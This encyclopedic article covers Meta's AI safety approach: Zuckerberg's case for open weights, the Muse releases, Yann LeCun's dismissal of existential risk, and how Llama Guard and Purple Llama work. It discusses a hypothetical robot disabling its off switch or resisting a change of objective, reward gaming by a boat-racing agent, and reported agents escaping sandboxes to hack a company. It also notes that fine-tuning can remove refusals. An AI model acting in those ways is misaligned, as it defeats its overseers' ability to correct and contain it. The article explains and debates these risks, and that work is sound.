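# Meta's approach to AI safety: open weights, Llama safeguards and Purple Llama

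## Zuckerberg's case for open weights, and what Meta released

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large artificial intelligence models. From 2023, unlike its main rivals, it published those models for outsiders to download, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that this made AI safer. Meta also gave developers free tools for filtering what goes into a model and what comes out, and it wrote rules for models that might contribute to a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, for many years its chief AI scientist, supported open models and argued in public that AI does not threaten human survival.

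A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model replies to a prompt. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. They can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to teach it legal vocabulary or alter how it responds to certain requests.

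Most of Meta's competitors keep their weights on their own servers. Customers send prompts and receive replies through a website or an API (application programming interface). TIME reported in 2024 that this lets companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic protect their intellectual property, watch how people use the models and shut out bad actors. A company that releases open weights gives up that control, since the model then runs on other people's machines. Meta usually calls its releases "open source", a term for software whose code anyone may read, change and share. The term fits only loosely, because Meta keeps the training data and parts of the method private, and its Llama licences restricted who could use the models and for what.

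An open release also cannot be undone. A company can repair or withdraw a faulty model on its own servers, but not the copies that others have already downloaded. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, the trained habit of declining dangerous requests. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* gives this as an argument against open weights, because an altered model may give malicious users knowledge of cyberattacks or biology.

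Meta launched its Llama family of open-weight models in February 2023. According to Fortune (2026), Llama gave Meta influence among developers, while rivals earned more by selling access to theirs. The last major version, Llama 4, appeared in April 2025 to poor reviews. Meta then created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The division's Muse models succeeded Llama in April 2026, and the first of them was closed.

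### The argument of the 2024 letter

Zuckerberg set out his safety case for open weights in July 2024 in a public letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". It accompanied a new generation of Llama models, and Meta claimed that the largest was the first open model to reach the frontier of AI capability. In the letter, he considered unintentional and intentional harm separately.

Zuckerberg expected open models to cause less unintentional harm because more people can examine and improve them. He wrote that open-source software has historically been more secure for this reason. The comparison holds only if outsiders can find faults in weights roughly as programmers find bugs in code, and if repairs then reach the people who run the model. The first condition is partly met. Researchers who have the weights can do experiments that an API rarely allows, such as inspecting the model's internal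 activity, but they cannot read weights the way they read a program, and without the training data it is hard to trace a fault to its cause. The second condition seems less likely to be met. Most users of a program install patches, but old copies of a model keep their flaws, and people who prefer a flawed version have no reason to upgrade.

Scrutiny does little to stop people who mean harm, so Zuckerberg's case for how to counter them relied on differences in computing power, or "compute". Governments and large companies have far more of it than criminal groups do. He argued that if everyone can use models of a similar generation, the large institutions "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". His argument depends on extra compute providing extra protection, on the institutions using it in time, and on the institutions themselves being benign.

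Critics quickly challenged these assumptions. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that defenders must stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once. He gave the example of a virus that may kill within days, while a treatment takes years to reach people. The strength of this objection depends on the field. In computer security, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and fix the same vulnerability, and more computing power helps. In biology, the slow steps are clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution, and no amount of computing power removes them entirely. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore most plausible for software and least plausible for engineered disease, but his letter's general references to "bad actors" cover both. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, questioned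 a different assumption, that powerful actors mean well. He said that authoritarian states would probably repurpose models like Llama to hold on to power, and that countries with weak institutions would suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

Zuckerberg also responded to the fear that open models would help China. He wrote that closing them "will not work" and would only put America and its allies at a disadvantage. He argued that China's spies are capable and that most technology companies fall far short of the security needed to stop them from stealing weights. A world of closed models, he argued, would therefore leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, while universities and small firms went without. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg "admits that advanced AI technology is easily stolen" and proposes to give it away for free.

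Zuckerberg's argument about theft, even if correct, applies only to states with serious intelligence services. A small group that could never break into Meta's servers can download the released weights. For these groups, Zuckerberg has to rely on the claim that better-equipped institutions will contain them.

Zuckerberg openly acknowledged a commercial motive. Apple's control of the iPhone had long limited what Meta could build, and its App Store takes a share of Meta's revenue. If Llama became the industry standard, Meta would not depend on another company's closed system in the same way. He added that closed AI companies make their money by selling access to their models, and suggested that this influences their warnings about open ones. Meta's own interests could likewise have influenced its case for open models. It earns its money mainly from advertising, so it lost less by giving a model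 away than those companies would. Bills then before legislators in California and Washington would also have limited what it could release.

### Llama in Chinese military research

A test of the China argument came within months. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report published on 1 November 2024, described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had taken an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters (in practice, weights) and fine-tuned it into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions about military operations. They hoped to explore strategic planning and command decisions later. Reuters also found a paper from a state aviation company about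 using Llama 2 to train electronic-warfare strategies, and another on "intelligence policing".

Llama's licence prohibited military use and espionage. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms on a model that was already public. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the project mattered much, because the researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records. She called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) used in ordinary training.

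She may well have been right. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT was able to do, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Llama gave China a military advantage, but it does show that a written ban in a licence did not stop even an institution that published its work under its own name. It did not test Zuckerberg's prediction that rival states would get hold of the technology anyway, because these researchers did not need to steal it. Also in November 2024, Meta changed its policy on military use to allow US government agencies to use Llama, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies.

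### Second thoughts, and a closed model

Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. In a podcast interview that Dataconomy later quoted, he said that if a model's abilities changed in some qualitative way "and we feel like it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't". In July 2025 he included this reservation in a public letter about Meta's aims, which Fortune (2025) reported. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". The decision to release now depended on the model, whereas the 2024 letter had presented openness as the safer course in general.

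The first big case was Muse Spark, which Meta put into its own assistant in April 2026 and offered to selected partners through an API preview. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the limited access made it more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which any customer could buy.

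Wang later gave a safety reason. "It actually triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training," he told Bloomberg, naming biological risk in particular. Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy* reproduced his remarks. The Next Web (2026) favored a commercial explanation, that a company trying to catch up with its rivals does not want to give them its technical advances. Both may be true. Meta's evaluation report for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, lends Wang some support. Meta (2026) classed that model as "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and as "moderate or lower" with them in place.

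That difference between a model with and without its safeguards matters a great deal for open release. Kahn reported that in one test, Muse Spark refused 98% of requests that might help somebody develop a bioweapon. That figure applies when Meta runs the model on its own servers. Once somebody downloads the model, they can fine-tune the refusals away, and the download doesn't include any filter that Meta runs around the model. A company could therefore consistently judge the same model safe to run on its own servers but unsafe to release for download.

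### Balance of power as a theory of safety

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg returned to the general argument in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people's values conflict. His remedy is to give each person a superintelligent agent and let the agents compete and check one another as people and institutions do. He reasons that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everybody had one. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others raise.

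The lawyer example works because a lawsuit is symmetrical, with a lawyer on each side and a judge who gives both a turn. Zuckerberg extends it to computer security, where he expects widely available AI to find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them. He cites Hugging Face, which hosts open models and had recently used such models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. In the long run, he expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

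Zuckerberg finds biology a harder case and says it calls for "additional humility", but he makes no exception for it. He writes that bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have seldom caused serious trouble, possibly because there is little money in it. He thinks laboratories should keep reducing the biological and chemical risks of their models, while governments control physical materials and approve treatments faster. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". But such work required rare expertise during the decades he cites, and the worry is that AI may supply that expertise. With open weights, Meta could also adjust only its later releases.

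His main proposal for government is that leading laboratories share training checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. The laboratories would give these to the US government, and provide engineers, so that officials could start securing critical systems before the finished model came out. He wants this instead of a fixed review period, because "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" and America could lose its lead over China through a month's delay. He concedes that taking more time may be safer when the lead is longer. The plan would give defenders a head start, but the government would have no power under it to stop a release, and a half-trained model is an imperfect guide to what the final one can do.

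Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is a real constraint on paper, but it is internal to Meta, which he acknowledges is a founder-controlled company. A founder who controls the shareholder vote has a large say in who the directors are.

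Zuckerberg applies the same theory to existential risk, the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from humanity. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the goals it ought to, which he takes to be its user's goals and not the company's. He argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". That inference is too quick, because wide use shows that people trust a product, and people have often trusted products that served them badly. A system that behaves well in daily errands might also behave differently when the stakes or its opportunities change.

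The essay's weakest point is a problem Zuckerberg raises himself. An AI that improves its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt and so outweigh everyone else combined. His answer is that the "significant majority" of intelligence must remain under people's direction, which requires building enough compute to serve people's goals while leaving some for self-improvement. But if his figure is right and everyone else's systems stay as they are, a self-improving system running on a share *f* of the world's compute pulls ahead once 100*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, or at about 1% of the total. Reserving most of the hardware for people would then do little to keep most intelligence under their direction, unless the improvements spread quickly to their systems. Zuckerberg says elsewhere in the essay that rivals copy innovations within months, so his answer depends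 on whether that would be soon enough.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejected the premise that anyone would be able to distribute superintelligence. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes him asking how Meta could control something far more capable than people when AI models, including one of Meta's, had just hacked other companies. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI matters for defence against hacking, but objected that a world where everyone used Meta's models would benefit only Meta.

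The technology newsletter Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied in more detail in *Superintelligence is a dragon*. It accused Zuckerberg of redefining safety as a matter of who holds power, when the urgent problem is whether anybody can control the systems at all. It also said he never explains how his approach would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The passage on biology supports this criticism, because it proposes waiting for harmful examples, and the first example could be the disaster. Platformer did grant that concentrated control of AI is a frightening prospect. That supports part of Zuckerberg's case, but it does not make wide distribution safe.

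### What Meta released in 2026

The essay came with a promise to resume "releasing some open source models", and Meta published one the same day.

| Date (2026) | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
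| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (the weights of Muse Spark 1.2) | Open weights, Muse Model License |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled it from the larger Muse, training the small model to imitate the big one. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence with no commercial restrictions. The Llama terms had required any service with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for a separate licence. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the end of "the janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-technology group OpenUK, said the licence was truly open source but that the model as a whole was not, without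 the training data and code.

Glimmer was less capable than frontier models. In *Muse Glimmer* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 35 on its general index, compared with 14 for the best-known Llama 4 model and 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, which was still closed. A Chinese open model of similar size, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 38. Reuters reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) that Zuckerberg was pressing Washington at the time to lower the barriers that he said held back American open models.

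The larger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token the model processes. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. Its licence is narrower than Glimmer's, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

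Meta wrote that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's scaling framework, the company's written rules for dangerous models. Such training protects against casual users, but its protection against determined ones is less clear because fine-tuning can undo the refusals it shapes. The PyTorch project's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced fine-tuning software for the model on the day of its release. Six months earlier, Meta had kept the first Muse Spark closed, which Wang attributed to biological risk. The October announcement does not compare the two models' biological risk.

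By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Three days before the open release, Meta had launched Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, available only through its own services. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported Wang as saying "we're still committed to open source", but Meta would not say whether it would open any of the Wonder models. In 2024 Meta had given away a model that it placed at the frontier, whereas in October 2026 it published the weights of one that it had just surpassed. This order lets outsiders use the stronger system for some time before anyone can download a model that matches it. Muse Spark Open was still the newest open-weight Muse model in early December.

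## Yann LeCun's case against existential risk

Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, thought an AI takeover was hardly worth fearing, whereas Zuckerberg argued that spreading powerful AI widely would keep people safe. At Bell Labs, LeCun had worked on convolutional networks, which became the dominant method for recognising images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both later warned that AI could threaten humanity. LeCun called the idea "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

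LeCun joined the company in 2013 to create its research laboratory, FAIR, which he directed until he became chief AI scientist in 2018. He set research directions and advised on strategy, but he told the US Senate in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) that his work did "not involve developing products or policies". His opinions are therefore a poor guide to Meta's safety rules, and Meta later adopted tests for loss of control, a danger he dismissed.

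In November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year. Meta had by then reorganised its AI work around Alexandr Wang's new division, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some senior FAIR directors had lost their jobs in a round of 600 layoffs. Global Finance attributes his exit to Zuckerberg's decision to let Wang supervise AI strategy. LeCun says he left to build "world models", systems that predict how their surroundings will change, because he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Both explanations could be true. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris and raised more than $1 billion. He is its executive chairman, and Meta agreed to be a partner, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*.

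### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network. They argued that people expect intelligent machines to seek power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so these systems have only the goals that people give them. They added that even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy.

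This shows that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but a machine might still seek power because it is useful for some other goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, since very different goals would lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about badly specified goals, raised it when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

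Russell asked readers to imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby may switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human would switch the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* otherwise. It does best by pressing the button whenever *p* is above zero, although nobody gave it fear, ambition or a survival instinct.

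LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. His remedy works in the example. If the designer subtracts a penalty *c* for disabling the human, pressing the button yields 1 − *c*, and the robot presses it only when *p* is greater than *c*. A large enough penalty stops the robot from pressing that button, but it doesn't stop the robot from locking the human out of the room unless the designer anticipated that and penalised it too. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and would have no need to kill anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

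LeCun also said the robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once the coffee arrives, which is true of errands but not of open-ended goals such as making as much money as possible. He pointed out that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses. He claimed that a specialised machine built to stop a rogue one would win "every time" if the two had similar computing resources, but gave little support for this beyond the general rule that specialised machines beat general ones. Zuckerberg later expressed a similar hope that AI agents will check one another. Bengio took Russell to be worried that the defending machine would carry weapons and might have faulty objectives itself.

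LeCun's most important reply is that people can correct an objective when it goes wrong. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell objected that Facebook had to change the objective because it was the wrong one, and that the company had given it to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing unusual in this, since institutions constantly discover side effects and adjust their rules.

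The Facebook case supports Russell's claim that capable people can easily choose a bad objective, and LeCun's claim that such mistakes can be fixed. But Facebook's software had no way to resist the fix. A machine that plans ahead would have the same reason to prevent a change of objective as to prevent a shutdown, because a robot sent to fetch coffee might not fetch it if given a new goal.

By the end, LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful, badly designed and impossible to modify. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who reviewed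 the exchange on his blog TurnTrout, complained that the participants should have been debating how probable power-seeking is. This seems right, because Russell's proof that an incentive to seek power can exist in a simple model doesn't establish how often trained systems would act on it. LeCun showed that safeguards are possible, but he didn't show that builders will choose adequate ones.

### Language models as a dead end

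LeCun also argued that the systems causing alarm were far from human intelligence. He told the Senate that language models worked better than he had expected but had limited ability to reason. He said that a child can quickly learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher, and that no robot could do the same.

In talks from 2023 he added a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and that no answer recovers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then

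(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of *e* = 0.01 per token, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. By this calculation, long chains of reasoning would almost always go wrong. To get half of its 1,000-token answers right, a model would need an error rate of about 0.07% per token.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. Tokens do not all have the same risk of error, because most words in a sentence follow easily from the rest. If a 1,000-token answer contains only ten hard choices, each with a 1% chance of error, the answer will be correct about 90% of the time.

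Models can also recover from mistakes by checking their earlier output for contradictions and backtracking. If a model that has gone wrong returns to the right track with probability *r* at each later token, its chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*) over a long answer. With *e* still at 0.01 and *r* at 0.1, that is about 91%, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. An external program that can identify correct answers helps further, because it can pick one out from several attempts. A model that succeeds 37% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

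By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. This work takes far more than 1,000 tokens, so the formula failed as a forecast of what systems built on language models could do. LeCun now makes an exception for these two fields. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge "except in mathematics and software development", according to a translation of his remarks as reported by Park (2026) for the Korean news site inews24. These fields are probably exceptions because a machine can check an answer by running the code or verifying the proof.

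LeCun's broader view is that a system needs a model of the physical world to act well in it. This view does not depend on the formula, and success in mathematics does not refute it. But if language models cannot reach human-level AI, the danger may still come later from a different design, possibly LeCun's own. He told the senators that AI might reach human level in "a decade or two", though he warned that the number could be wrong.

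### Safety by design

LeCun set out that design in his 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which proposes a way to construct "autonomous intelligent agents". He calls the approach objective-driven AI, and his slides from July 2023 describe its parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores how bad they are. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest cost.

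Part of the cost measures progress on the task, such as how far the coffee is from the person who asked for it. Another part is a set of fixed guardrails, such as a rule against moving a knife quickly near people. If the guardrails are only added to the task cost, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them, as in the coffee example when *p* exceeded *c*. If they are strict constraints, the planner rejects every plan it predicts will break one.

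This would improve on chatbots' trained refusals, which an unusual prompt may get around. A planner under strict constraints would check every plan against the same rules however the user phrased the request. But it checks predicted states, so it would miss any harm that its world model fails to predict. Somebody must also write rules that capture what people care about.

The essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* identifies that last task as the main difficulty. It says the architecture might lead to controllable and even kind machines, but only if someone first solves a hard problem in the "intrinsic cost" module, the built-in part of the objective. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, gave the senators a small example of how this goes wrong. Programmers wanted an AI to steer a boat through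 a course as fast as possible, but they specified the reward badly, and the system learned to collect the most points by crashing.

LeCun answered in 2019 that the objective should have a trainable part, so that handlers could teach a machine to behave much as parents teach children. He also proposed that if machines became clever enough to foil human attempts at setting their objectives, equally powerful machines could set them. Bengio objected that learned judges of this sort tend to be biased, and that a system optimised against a fixed judge goes wrong. He thought the research still had many unknowns, but he did not oppose it. Training may therefore reduce the work of writing rules by hand, but designers still have to check whether the machine learned the rules they meant.

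Open release makes the design harder to rely on. LeCun expected machines to be easier to control than people because "we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function", but anyone who downloads the system will also be able to modify its objective function and its guardrails.

### Control by a few companies

LeCun thought that fear of AI could itself cause a catastrophe. In a post on X quoted in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would favour their companies. He told fellow scientists who warned of doom that they were helping a campaign to ban open research. If the campaign succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI".

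He made the case more calmly at a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing on 19 September 2023, published as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He expected AI assistants to mediate everyone's dealings with the digital world and become the repository of all human knowledge. He argued that no single company could represent every language and culture, so such a system "cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous". He did not want the government to require openness and accepted that some models should stay closed, but he asked that open models "not be regulated out of existence". He also supported common standards for transparency and for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

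Ding agreed that openness helps basic technology spread, but was less convinced that it was the best way to reduce harm from specific powerful models. He thought offering a model through an API balanced control with research access. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, was reminded of social media companies that had promised to democratise access and add guardrails afterwards.

LeCun's worry about concentrated control is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on takeover being unlikely. A few companies could gain too much power over information and also lose control of what they build. If both dangers are real, a law that restricts open models may reduce the risk of takeover while concentrating power further, so the case for such a law still depends partly on how large the takeover risk is. Meta has since released Muse Spark as a closed model, which is awkward for LeCun's side.

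LeCun defended his position before a live audience on 22 June 2023 in the Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) reports that the two opponents had different reasons. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future but said people would keep it docile, and that the "good guys" would have better AI than malicious users. He rated the existential risk the same as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Von Wendt openly favours the other side.

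Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI poses an existential threat and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, 64% still supported it and 36% opposed it, so LeCun and Mitchell won under rules that reward the side that gains votes. The voting system had failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. The result is weak evidence about their arguments, because a three-point shift could easily come from differences in who replied.

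### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has remained unconcerned about existential risk since leaving Meta. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview published on 1 October 2026, Forlini (2026) asked him about a run of incidents in which AI agents had gone out of control, including the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, for being "leaky and horribly designed".

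LeCun's explanation fits Russell's side of the 2019 debate better than his own, though he may be right about the cause, and the hacking of a company is far less serious than human extinction. By his account, the agents had no urge to dominate anyone and did harm by carrying out their instructions. His argument had also assumed that designers would not be foolish enough to omit safeguards, but the company that built the agents, one of the richest and most experienced in the field, failed to contain them properly.

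He was harsher about the people who worry about existential risk. He called effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, "super toxic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". He believes that warnings from AI companies frighten the public and damage the industry. They may well do so, but that has no bearing on whether they are true. LeCun himself now runs a company whose investors are betting that he is right about language models.

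In Seoul eleven days later, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed calls to slow development. He said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Fine-tuning offers less assurance for models with open weights.

He also argued that no superhuman system will appear overnight because AI improves gradually in many fields, and that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. He had also compared AI to aviation in 2019, when he conceded that there would be mistakes and recalled that early jetliners lost their wings. Each of those crashes destroyed only one aircraft, so engineers could investigate it and learn from it. Bengio replied at the time that as AI systems grow more powerful, even gradually, each mistake can do more harm and leave less time to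 react.

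## Purple Llama and Llama Guard: how the safeguards work

Anyone who builds a product on an open model takes over much of the work of making it safe. Meta began to supply tools for that work on 7 December 2023, when it launched Purple Llama, a collection of free safety software and tests. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) advised developers to check and filter everything that goes into and comes out of a language model. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. Meta chose purple, the mix of red and blue, because it wanted the project to do both.

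The first release contained a set of tests, CyberSecEval, and a filter, Llama Guard. In April 2025 Meta added LlamaFirewall, which protects agents (systems in which a model uses tools and acts on its own).

| Tool | What it checks | First release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Harmful content in prompts and replies | 2023 | Llama 4 community licence (version 4) |
| CyberSecEval | Whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks | 2023 | MIT |
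| LlamaFirewall | Prompt injection, agents that stray from their task, insecure code | 2025 | Open source |

Meta had promised permissive licences for both research and commercial use across the project. The MIT licence is consistent with that promise because it lets anyone use and change the software with almost no conditions. The Llama licences fit it less well. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, the terms for Llama 3.2's image-reading models, including the safety filter, gave no rights to people or companies based in the European Union.

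### How Llama Guard labels a conversation

Llama Guard is a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built it by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, to classify text. A developer's program sends it one block of text with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the answer. Llama Guard replies "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as O3 for criminal planning. The developer's program then acts on the answer, for example by blocking the message. The program can also use the probability of the answer's first word as a score, which lets the developer choose how strict the filter is.

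Llama Guard checks the user's prompt and the model's reply separately. In an example from the paper by Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The reply falls under criminal planning even though the question is harmless. The researchers found that the moderation tools then available, which companies had built for online comments and posts, did not distinguish between checking prompts and checking replies.

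Llama Guard's original list had six categories of harmful content: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A developer can change the list by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, might need a looser rule about drugs. To teach the model to judge text by the list in the prompt, the researchers took some harmful conversations from the training data, deleted the categories they violated from the list, and changed the correct answer to "safe".

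Meta built the training data from prompts that Anthropic had published from its research on harmlessness. An internal Llama model wrote replies to them, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled both the prompts and the replies. Meta used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs for training and the rest for testing. The dataset is small and uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm, of which probably only about 22 were in the test set. The weapons category, which covers biological and chemical agents as well as guns and explosives, had 166 prompts.

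Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and with Perspective, a tool for finding abusive comments. They scored each filter by the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, against recall, the share of harmful items that are flagged, as the filter becomes stricter. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Filter | Meta's test, prompts | Meta's test, replies | OpenAI's test | ToxicChat |
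|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own test is mostly to be expected, because Meta's staff labelled that test by the same rules they used for training. The other tools had no category for illegal weapons. ToxicChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, is a fairer comparison because none of the three tools had trained on it. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard's lead over OpenAI's tool shrinks to about 0.04.

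The evidence that developers can adapt the filter is better. On OpenAI's test, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples per category raised the latter score to 0.872, higher than that of OpenAI's own tool. After fine-tuning on a fifth of the ToxicChat training data, Llama Guard matched an ordinary Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of it. The researchers acknowledged that their own fine-tuning data was entirely in English and that an attacker might manipulate the filter through the text it reads.

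### From six categories to images

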